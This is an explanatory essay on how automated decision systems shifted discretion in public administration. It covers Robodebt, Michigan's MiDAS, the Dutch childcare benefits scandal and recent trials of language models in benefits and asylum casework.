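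Bovens and Zouridis traced how this kind of officer disappeared from the Dutch student grants system. Originally, officers decided whether a student was gifted and poor enough to get a grant, and how much to pay. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on.

The first computers, in the mid-1960s, only stored information and printed officers' decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the step before it, and officers gradually lost discretion. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed a decision and the officer pressed a button to accept it. A detailed new law in 1986 removed that step too. Clerks typed in students' forms, the computer decided, and a person considered the case only if the student objected.

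Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff still handle individual cases but software largely determines the result. Around 1996, the agency began moving to a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff don't handle ordinary cases. Students enter their own data, other agencies supply the rest, and the remaining employees maintain the software, run the help desk or deal with objections.

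Dutch speeding fines changed in a similar way. A police officer who stopped a driver could give a warning instead of a ticket, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. After 1990, cameras and computers issued standard fines. By 2002 the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign, and the collection agency had no way to make one.

In these agencies, discretion passed to the system designers, lawyers and IT specialists who decided how to define vague terms and which databases to connect. For instance, designers had to interpret the law when they turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation.

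Zouridis and colleagues returned to the subject in 2020 and reported that computers had decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014 and were deciding about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. They also found that more people had acquired discretion. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building and proposes its own improvements to the software. Data analysts look for patterns that suggest whom to check or how to nudge people into paying.

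Formally, ministers and senior managers still have to approve what these specialists propose, but a manager can't exercise much judgement over a rule that nobody can read. In the child benefit and income tax systems, the software had grown over so many years that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of it.

Mistakes also spread from one agency to the next. The Dutch tax office puts the income figure it settles into a national database, and other agencies use that figure to calculate benefits. In the systems Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff sometimes could not delete a wrong decision once the software had stored it as a code, and could only attach a note. A citizen who persuades one officer that the figure is wrong may therefore have to start again with another agency.

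### Officers who steer the software

Officers sometimes keep using their judgement after software arrives. Raso (2017), in *Displacement as Regulation*, studied officers in Ontario's social assistance programme, Ontario Works, who used new case management software. The software could have turned them into data entry clerks, but they learned to enter clients' details in ways that produced decisions closer to what they thought the client needed and the law required.

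Suppose a claimant's brother gives her money every month. The software reduces her benefit if an officer enters the money as income, but not if the officer enters it as a loan. When the facts are unclear, either entry may be defensible, so the officer makes the decision by choosing one, even though the software calculates the benefit.

Raso's study is qualitative, so it shows that officers did this but not how often they did it or whether the results were fairer. It is still evidence against any simple claim that software ends officers' discretion. Bovens and Zouridis might reply that these officers still typed in the data, which makes Ontario Works a screen-level bureaucracy. In their later work with van Eck, they accept that officers who control a system's inputs can keep some control over its outputs. Officers lose this option when the facts come from another agency's database or a form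 the citizen fills in.

This method has serious drawbacks, even when an officer uses it for a sympathetic reason, such as getting a desperate family its money. Raso found that colleagues all knew about it, while managers, auditors and benefit recipients could not see it. An officer can also use it against a claimant he or she dislikes, who will see only a refusal that appears to come from a computer. It also makes the records less reliable as training data for any later model.

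An agency that discovers such workarounds should first find out which rules officers are avoiding, because each workaround suggests that a rule gives results they consider wrong. It could then let officers override the software openly and record their reasons. Blocking the workarounds would make the records tidier but leave the bad rules in place.

### Robodebt: an average in place of an investigation

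Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only a total for a longer period. The scheme estimated fortnightly income by spreading that total evenly over the period, a method called income averaging.

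Suppose a woman earns $26,000 between July and December, at $2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and receives benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the tax year, so she seems to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits.

If the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (invented figures), the software will calculate that she should have received only $100 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, it will calculate an overpayment of $450 each time, or $5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing.

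Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. It can also understate a real debt. Someone who secretly earned the whole $26,000 during six months on benefits would owe $7,150 under the same rules, but averaging would again produce $5,850. An expert who wrote a report for the official inquiry explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

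Before Robodebt, officers had used averaging, but they had also investigated. They examined the file, talked to the recipient and used their legal powers to ask employers for information, according to inquiry findings reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, a lobby group. Under Robodebt, the recipient received an income figure and had to disprove it, or the system raised a debt, potentially with a 10 per cent penalty. Considine, McGann and colleagues add in *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* that the scheme issued debt notices without human oversight and gave people few details of the calculation.

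The officials who designed the scheme therefore still exercised judgement, but the officers who could have telephoned an employer no longer did. The Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and the social services minister put it forward in 2015. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the scheme's use of averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the rules for calculating income.

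Tribunal members exercised judgement too, but only over individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous first-tier tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued. A recipient who won an appeal escaped the debt, but the software kept applying the same rule to everyone else. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry as calling the system "extremely rigid", because the coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them.

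Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the inquiry. The government continued the scheme until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. By then it had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023). Mothers told the inquiry that their children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The inquiry concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

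Victims are still waiting for some of the compensation. A first settlement distributed about $112 million in 2022. The victims' lawyers appealed in 2024, and the Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026 that requires the government to pay another $475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so the average share is $3,800. The lawyers expect to start paying before the end of 2026. The government had expected the scheme to save money, but TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts its total repayment and compensation costs at $2.4 billion.

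Holding individuals responsible has proved harder. The inquiry used a sealed chapter to refer some people for civil or criminal prosecution, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission later reinvestigated six of them. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, criticises the Commission for holding its hearings in private and says its report "all but exonerated" Scott Morrison, the minister who had put the scheme forward, and Kathryn Campbell, a senior public servant.

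### MiDAS: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Robodebt by automating accusations of fraud. The state was in financial trouble and paid $47 million for the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. Giest and Klievink (2022) report in *More than a digital system* that the agency also let go about a third of the employees who dealt directly with the public.

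When MiDAS flagged a claimant as suspect, it sent an online questionnaire with ready-made answers. Some answers automatically led to a finding against the claimant, and so did failing to reply within ten days. The system also searched six years of old claims, so a questionnaire could concern a job the claimant had left years before. After a finding, the state seized people's tax refunds, took money from their wages and sometimes added civil penalties.

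Fraud normally requires intent, and neither a mismatch between two records nor an unanswered questionnaire proves intent. The claimant may have typed a wrong date, moved house, or never opened the message. An officer can ask what happened. The designers of MiDAS gave it authority to decide even though it had no way of finding out.

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85 per cent were wrong. A person had been involved in some way in another 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false.

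Comparing the two groups isn't a fair test of officers against software, because the groups may have contained different kinds of case. The officers involved probably stopped some false accusations, but they still let errors through at a rate that would be absurd in any other part of the agency's work. A rule that only required a human signature on each finding might have done no better.

Fraud accusations had risen to five times their previous level, which could mean that the new software was detecting fraud the old system had missed, or that it was flagging people wrongly. The agency could have discovered the problem by checking just ten automatic findings chosen at random. With an error rate of 85 per cent, at least five of them would almost certainly have been wrong.

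After the criticism, the agency had to create new jobs overseeing the system and its data, and Michigan changed its law. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, at least seven years after the findings against the people it had accused.

### The Dutch benefits scandal: officers without the reasons

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officers still decided the cases. The tax agency's benefits department paid part of parents' childcare costs. After a large fraud involving another benefit, politicians and senior officials wanted the department to find more fraud.

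According to Giest and Klievink, the department trained a model on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used it to give new ones a risk score. Officers received the 100 applications with the highest scores, and would have received 100 even if every parent had been honest. They could not tell whether a high score meant a high risk, because they had no access to the factors that had produced it.

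An officer who knows that the model flagged a family for an unusually large number of childcare hours can check the hours and close the file. If the officer doesn't know why the family was flagged, they have to search its paperwork for something wrong, and a long enough search will usually find something. A parent who could not produce a receipt for a small sum might have to repay the whole allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The parents with the lowest incomes and highest debts suffered most, and some lost their homes or jobs.

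The agency's structure made this harder to notice. A specialist team looked for fraud and another team decided on benefits, and managers assumed this separation protected parents. In practice, the deciding team treated flagged parents as possible fraudsters from the start and expected them to prove otherwise. Officers who thought a parent had simply made a mistake had the formal power to say so, but felt they had little freedom to depart from what the system indicated. One former director-general told the parliamentary inquiry that staff could no longer really assess the substance of a case.

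The harshest part of the process was a legal interpretation rather than a calculation. The agency believed the law required parents who could not account for part of the cost to repay everything, and the highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the agency had also unlawfully used applicants' nationality as a risk indicator in the model. Officers who didn't know what was in the score could not have objected to the use of nationality.

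The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state has since offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each, though this may cover only part of the damage for a family that lost its home.

### Four faults that need different remedies

People often describe all three cases as failures of automation, but they combined several faults that an agency would have to correct separately.

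| Fault | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rule | Annual earnings spread evenly over the year | No reply within ten days counted as fraud | One missing receipt could cost the whole allowance |
| Software alone decided against people | Yes | Yes, in most of the cases reviewed | No, officers decided |
| Missing information | When the person earned the money | Whether a mistake was deliberate | Why the model had flagged the file |
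| Burden of proof on the citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Correcting only the second fault would have helped less than it seems. Approve-only automation would have prevented the automatic debts in Australia and the automatic fraud findings in Michigan. It would not have changed the Dutch process, which already satisfied any law that merely requires an officer to decide. In Australia, an officer who had to sign debts calculated by averaging and had no time to contact employers would still have signed false ones.

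The averaging calculation could have been fairly harmless if the agency had used it only for triage. An officer would have seen that the woman with $26,000 seemed to have earned money while on benefits, asked her employer for the dates, and closed the file. She might never have known. Nobody would have received a false debt, though officers would have wasted some time on cases like hers, which is a reason to find a better signal.

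All three schemes put the burden of proof on the citizen, which made their other faults more damaging. An agency that has to prove a debt must stop when information is missing, but if the citizen has to disprove it, the debt stands. Old payslips are hard to find, and the people least able to find them are often ill, in debt or between addresses. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 false notices and 600 people disprove theirs. The other 400 will appear in its records as confirmed debts and introduce errors into any model trained on them.

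The 57 recommendations of Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal with most of these faults. The commission recommends that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that lawyers in the social services department finish a draft opinion within three months or record why they haven't. It also recommends that the benefits agency consult front-line staff when it designs a programme, have its senior managers spend some time doing front-line work, and stop its system from automatically removing the file marker that warns officers someone is vulnerable.

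On automation, the inquiry asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework and a body to audit automated decisions. It said agencies should explain in plain language how their systems work, give people a clear way to seek review, and release the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Twenty-one years earlier, Bovens and Zouridis had proposed publishing decision trees and introducing parliamentary checks on how agencies turn law into software. They also wanted hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when the result is plainly unjust.

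Publishing the rules would have been particularly useful in Australia, because any welfare lawyer who read "divide annual income by 26" would have seen the problem. It would have helped less in the Netherlands, where a parent could have learned little from the weights in a model. Hardship clauses apply only when someone asks, so an agency should also let officers apply them without a request.

According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations at least in principle, but promised only to consider the legal framework and the audit body. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, concludes that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes. That criticism seems fair, since better reviews help someone given a false debt, but Robodebt continued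 partly because officials could lose individual appeals without having to change the rule.

### What officers got wrong on their own

This does not mean that agencies should go back to leaving everything to officers. The old Dutch student grants office gave women less money than men because it assumed that women could sew their own clothes. Its head once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education, though a student who came by bus might have had richer parents. As Bovens and Zouridis remark, software is not influenced by what an official happens to see out of the window.

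Considine and colleagues report Lipsky's view that street-level work requires "judgement that cannot be programmed". He was surely right about some of it, such as deciding whether a frightened claimant is hiding something or is confused. But the judgement about sewing could easily have been programmed, which would have made it much easier to find and remove. When such a rule exists only in officers' heads, an applicant who loses money because of it may never learn of it.

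Combining officers with software can be worse than properly using either one alone. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research which found that most errors in benefit decisions occurred where the software gave only partial support, because officials relied on it too heavily. They suggest that the screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of their three types for this reason. That research dates from 2000, but the officers who handled the Dutch parents' cases were in much the same position, because a score influenced them and they had too little information to question it.

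An agency can avoid some of this by keeping a record of who chose each interpretation in its software and who can suspend it. Officers who keep seeing the same unjust result, and tribunals that keep overturning it, should be able to report it to that person, who should have to reply in writing within a fixed time. If three tribunals reject a calculation in one month, the software should stop using it against anyone until a lawyer has decided whether the tribunals were right.

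## Do language models change which cases need an officer?

Most of the systems described so far decide from recorded facts, such as an age, a sum of money or a ticked box. An officer had to read letters, medical reports and interview transcripts, or a clerk had to turn them into codes. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can work directly from these documents. It learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it compare two accounts, find the relevant passage in a policy manual and draft reasons for a decision.

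A language model also writes paragraphs instead of producing a score that an agency can compare with a threshold, and a wrong paragraph usually reads as smoothly as a right one. An agency can prompt the model for a confidence score, but must test it against decided cases, like any other score.

### One claim, two systems

Suppose a care assistant leaves her job and claims unemployment benefit. She ticks "resigned" on the form and attaches a letter about lifting patients alone at night, with a doctor's note about her back. Her employer disputes the claim on a form and attaches a letter saying it had offered her lighter work. In this invented scheme, someone who resigns for health reasons qualifies unless they turned down suitable work from the same employer.

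An older system reads only the forms and the wage records. It confirms that she earned enough to qualify, finds the codes for a resignation and a dispute, and sends the claim to an officer, as it would for anyone with those two codes. The officer reads the letters, looks up the rule on health, writes to both sides, waits for their answers and decides.

A language model can read the whole file before the officer opens it. It can list the key evidence: on 3 March the doctor advised against lifting, the employer says it offered day shifts a week later, and the claimant's letter doesn't mention an offer. It can also find the health rule and draft a question for each side. If the employer then admits that it never made the offer, the claim becomes routine, and software could approve it. If the claimant replies that she refused day shifts because nobody could look after her father, someone has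 to decide whether the work was suitable.

Language models would mainly reduce one of the American bank's two streams of exceptions, the one that arose because software could not read a cheque. The models also make mistakes that the older system could not, such as giving the wrong date for the offer or leaving out the employer's letter.

In *AI can help government work better*, an opinion piece in FedScoop, Paul Decker of the research company Mathematica imagines an "eligibility copilot" that would read photographed payslips, leases and medical records, flag only the cases that need judgement and draft notices for staff to check. Decker cites King County in Washington State, where officials estimate that AI removes sensitive information from a property tax exemption application in under five seconds instead of 30 minutes. The time saving is large, but this task does not involve deciding who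 gets the exemption.

### How much of the work counted as routine?

The best measure from before recent models comes from Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024), in *AI for bureaucratic productivity*. They listed 377 services that British central government offers to the public, which handle roughly a billion transactions a year. More than 600 million are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed. They concentrated on 201 services that require a decision, which handle about 143 million transactions a year.

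They broke each service into tasks, about seven on average, and classed each task as routine or non-routine. Their index is in effect the share of a service's tasks that are routine, so a service with six routine tasks out of eight scores 0.75. Following earlier work in labour economics, they called a service highly automatable if it scored 0.75 or more.

On this measure, 149 of the 201 services were highly automatable, and they handled 84 per cent of the 143 million transactions. Saving one minute on each of those would free about 1,200 years of full-time work annually. Every service run by the two driving agencies was highly automatable. Benefits were among the least automatable topics, and appeals against visa decisions were among the least automatable services.

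The index counts tasks within a service, not cases, so the 84 per cent figure does not mean that only 16 per cent of cases need an officer. If a service scores 0.75 but its two non-routine tasks come up in every case, an officer still has to handle every case. The researchers also worked out the tasks mostly from public web pages, without help from the departments, and did not know how much of the work software was already doing.

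The index is built on the assumption that software is best at tasks people can express as explicit rules, an idea from the economists who studied the bank. Language models weaken that assumption, because nobody can write complete rules for comparing a claimant's letter with an employer's. Straub and colleagues anticipated this by separately grading 20 services below the cut-off for their potential to benefit from generative AI (software that creates new text or images). Fourteen had medium potential and one had high. A low score in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that a service needs officers now.

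Nobody has a good replacement for the index yet. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) examined more than 1,300 papers on tests of AI systems, looking for tests that were realistic, specific to the public sector, based on whole processes and scored on what public agencies need. No test met all the criteria. An agency that wants to know how well a model handles its files will have to test the model on those files.

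### What agencies have measured

The fullest official evaluation is *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The ministry tried two tools between May and December 2024, neither of which can decide a claim. One summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages, and the other searches official information about applicants' home countries.

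Officers with the summaries spent 23 minutes (32 per cent) less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. Those with the search tool spent 37 minutes less per case looking for country information. Reviewers who checked a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without each tool. The officers logged their own times, and the ministry chose offices that were available rather than typical.

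Technical specialists checked every summary before officers saw it and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore could not show whether officers would have noticed the faulty summaries, which makes its finding on quality less useful. An office that summarised 1,000 interviews without this check would give its officers about 90 faulty summaries, but the specialists' checking takes up part of the 23 minutes saved. Even with the faulty summaries removed, 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the rest. Some users saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from.

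The ministry planned to roll out the summaries in January 2026, according to *Saving time, risking lives* (Alsherif, 2026), an article for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group. In a parliamentary answer that April, the minister Alex Norris (2026) called the summary tool an aid to casework that officers cannot use to decide a claim. One objection, from a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law website, is that both tools "create new text" for the officer instead of only organising the sources. The objection has force because an officer who relies on the summary to refresh his memory may decide a different case from the one the applicant presented, for example if she mentioned on page 34 that police came looking for her brother and the summary omits it.

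*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with Colorado's unemployment agency. Eight officers drafted follow-up questions on old claims, with a language model in some weeks and without it in others. Across 788 drafts, the model saved an average of four seconds, which could easily be chance. It sped up work on claims that were already quick, but on complicated ones officers spent the time saved on editing. Senior staff who compared the drafts without knowing which had used the model saw no overall improvement in quality.

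In 54 per cent of comparisons, the same reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to those the agency had originally sent, and in 31 per cent they preferred the original questions. This comparison alone would make the tool look successful, but the officers in the trial also beat the original questions when they worked without the model, perhaps because they were more skilled than average or had no backlog to clear. The model did seem to help the two officers who said that it often suggested new topics. The trial used a small model that could run inside the agency's own secure system, so it provides little evidence about what the strongest models can do.

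Nevada's figures need similar care. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, reported that AI had cut the time taken to decide unemployment appeals by up to 75 per cent. Yet in March 2026 the state was still preparing to launch the tool, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. The department's director said these faults had been fixed.

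Nevada's tool can draft a ruling in five minutes, and the officer's review adds 10 to 30. Without the tool, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so the tool could save a great deal of time on long appeals and none on the shortest. The contract requires that 90 per cent of the tool's rulings be correct in the judgment of staff, though the state wants a somewhat higher rate. At 90 per cent, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong. If officers caught 80 of those, 20 people or employers would still receive a wrong ruling.

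Ohio has used a model for a more modest purpose, to condense the manual that officers use for unemployment claims and to look for gaps and inconsistencies in the rules. StateTech (2026) reports that staff research time fell by about 30 per cent, while the agency projects that claims will take only about 5 per cent less time to process. Most of the processing time is presumably spent on things other than research, such as waiting for an employer to reply.

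The US Social Security Administration has a tool for analysing medical records in disability claims. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes it as part of a wider upgrade. The agency's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026) reports that examiners now clear 13 per cent more cases a week. It lists that gain alongside other changes, including faster decisions under examiners' own authority, so the figure does not measure the effect of AI. Doctors also produce some medical records with AI, the subject of a workshop the agency sponsored at the National Academies (2026), so one model may soon be summarising records that another wrote.

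### Canada's rule and a refusal letter

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, is stricter. In a February 2026 briefing note, it states that it does not allow generative AI tools "in support of decision-making on client applications". In its AI strategy, the department reasons that it should avoid models whose logic nobody can explain, because applicants are entitled to a meaningful explanation. Unlike a decision tree, which always sends the same application down the same path, a language model may write something different the second time, making it harder for a court or another officer to reconstruct what happened.

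The rule is less clear than it sounds, because someone has to decide where processing stops and support for a decision begins. The note also says that the department uses generative AI to create summaries, and IRCC's strategy mentions internal guidelines for using it "in application processing".

That same month, the department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist working at McMaster University, on the grounds that her duties did not match the work experience she had claimed. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that the refusal letter described her as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never done or claimed to have done. The letter disclosed that generative AI had been used and said that an officer had verified the generated content. According to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*,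 which quotes the Toronto Star's report, the letter also said that generative AI was not used to make or recommend the decision. The department reopened the file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider.

Her lawyer believes that the model invented the duties. That may well be true, though somebody could also have mixed up two files. The department's denial may be literally true. If software supplied a false description of her job and an officer correctly concluded that an electrician's duties did not fit, the software determined the result without recommending one. The officer seems to have applied a sound rule to wrong facts, which the promised check did not catch. In Dakar, the wrong facts came from officers, who entered them into a sound formula.

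### When applying becomes easy

Applicants can use language models too. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for services under strain because AI had made it easier to send them requests. They searched 12 countries and found 84 potential cases in 11 of them. They included a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to reduce the effort of applying, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other reputable source who blamed AI. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases.

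In 87 per cent of the cases, the explanation was that AI makes sophisticated text easy to produce. Submissions became longer or more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attribute a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. They have received some submissions of more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people have applied for disability benefit with medical certificates forged using AI.

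This evidence doesn't prove that AI caused the increases. Only 25 of the cases include figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Officials may blame AI for a backlog with other causes. They may also miss its effect on short online forms, where an application written with AI looks like any other. The researchers make no causal claim and describe the strain so far as moderate.

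Even a small increase in work can make a queue of exceptions much longer. Connecticut's labour commissioner told legislators that 39 officers each handled about 55 disputed unemployment claims a week and that 10,641 claims were waiting (Bartolomeo, 2026). Together the officers can decide about 2,145 claims a week, so the queue is about five weeks' work. The table shows how a year of modest changes would affect the queue if claims had previously been arriving at that same rate and no staff were added.

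| Change | Claims arriving each week | Claims decided each week | Queue after a year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,145 | 2,145 | 10,600 | 5 weeks |
| 10% more claims | 2,360 | 2,145 | 21,800 | 10 weeks |
| Each claim takes 10% longer | 2,145 | 1,950 | 20,800 | 11 weeks |
| Both | 2,360 | 1,950 | 31,900 | 16 weeks |

The queue keeps growing because the officers already had no spare time. Automating routine cases protects them only if the additional cases are routine. They may not be, because people who used to be put off by a difficult form may have more complicated lives than those who always managed it. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications a week and sends 2,000 to officers. If 2,000 more arrive and half of them need an officer, applications rise by 20 per cent but the officers' work rises by 50 per cent.

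Some of the new applicants will be entitled to what they ask for, and the change helps them. This is a good argument against the quickest remedies, which make applying harder again. Schmitz and colleagues found such measures in 14 of their cases. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Fees work, but they deter poor people more than rich ones, and they don't stop someone who has paid from sending a 4,000-page letter. In 21 cases, governments brought in AI tools of their own. The researchers would prefer agencies to check in advance which services are exposed and link those services to digital identity, so that software could limit the number of requests per person.

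### Ability or authority?

If models keep improving and the number of applications keeps rising, agencies will want to have software decide more of the exceptions. Whether that is a good idea depends on why officers were deciding them.

One view is that agencies need officers only where machines perform worse, so the officers' share of cases should shrink as machines improve. This is the old Fitts list, which divides tasks between people and machines by which does them better, except that the division changes over time. The best argument for this view, which also applies to laws that require an officer for every case, is that a less accurate officer costs some claimants money they were owed.

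The other view is that some decisions need an accountable person however capable the machine is, because someone who loses her income or her right to stay in a country should be able to point to a person who could have decided otherwise and must answer for the decision. In its strategy, IRCC promises to keep human oversight at every step and accepts responsibility for everything its AI does. Law360 Canada reports that Canadian courts have accepted the department's use of technology where an officer remains responsible for the final decision. The union representing Nevada's state workers says that AI should never replace their judgement, though it also has an interest in protecting their jobs.

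People who say that only an officer has the authority to decide often defend that view with an argument about ability. They say that an officer must check the model because models invent things. That is true, but it would no longer be a reason to require an officer if models stopped inventing things. An agency should state which reason it is relying on. If the reason is accuracy, it should publish the error rate at which it would let the software decide. If the reason is authority, better software is irrelevant, and the agency should be willing to say how many extra errors it would accept to keep the decision with an officer.

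The ability view works poorly wherever the law leaves a real choice. A model can be better than an officer at determining whether the employer offered the care assistant day shifts, because that is a question of fact. But there may be two lawful answers to whether an agency should waive a debt because she is caring for her father. Nevada judges its tool by whether officers agree with it, which cannot show that the model is better than they are.

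A weakness of the authority view is that the accountable person may not actually think about the case. An officer signed off on Adé's imaginary wiring job. Written reasons used to be some evidence that an officer had thought about a file, although Canadian officers' use of stock paragraphs had already weakened that evidence. A language model can now write specific, fluent reasons for either outcome in seconds. One remedy would be to let the model draft the history of the case but require the officer to write the paragraph giving the deciding reasons.

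It is sensible to assign reading, searching, calculating and approving to whichever does them better, the machine or the officer, and to keep officers for decisions that take something serious away from someone and leave the decision-maker room for choice. The share of decisions that need an officer will not shrink as models improve, and staffing them costs money. If an agency makes 1,000 such decisions a week and each deserves half an hour of reading by an officer, it needs about 14 full-time officers to do that reading. If applications double and the agency still has 14 officers, each case gets 15 minutes.
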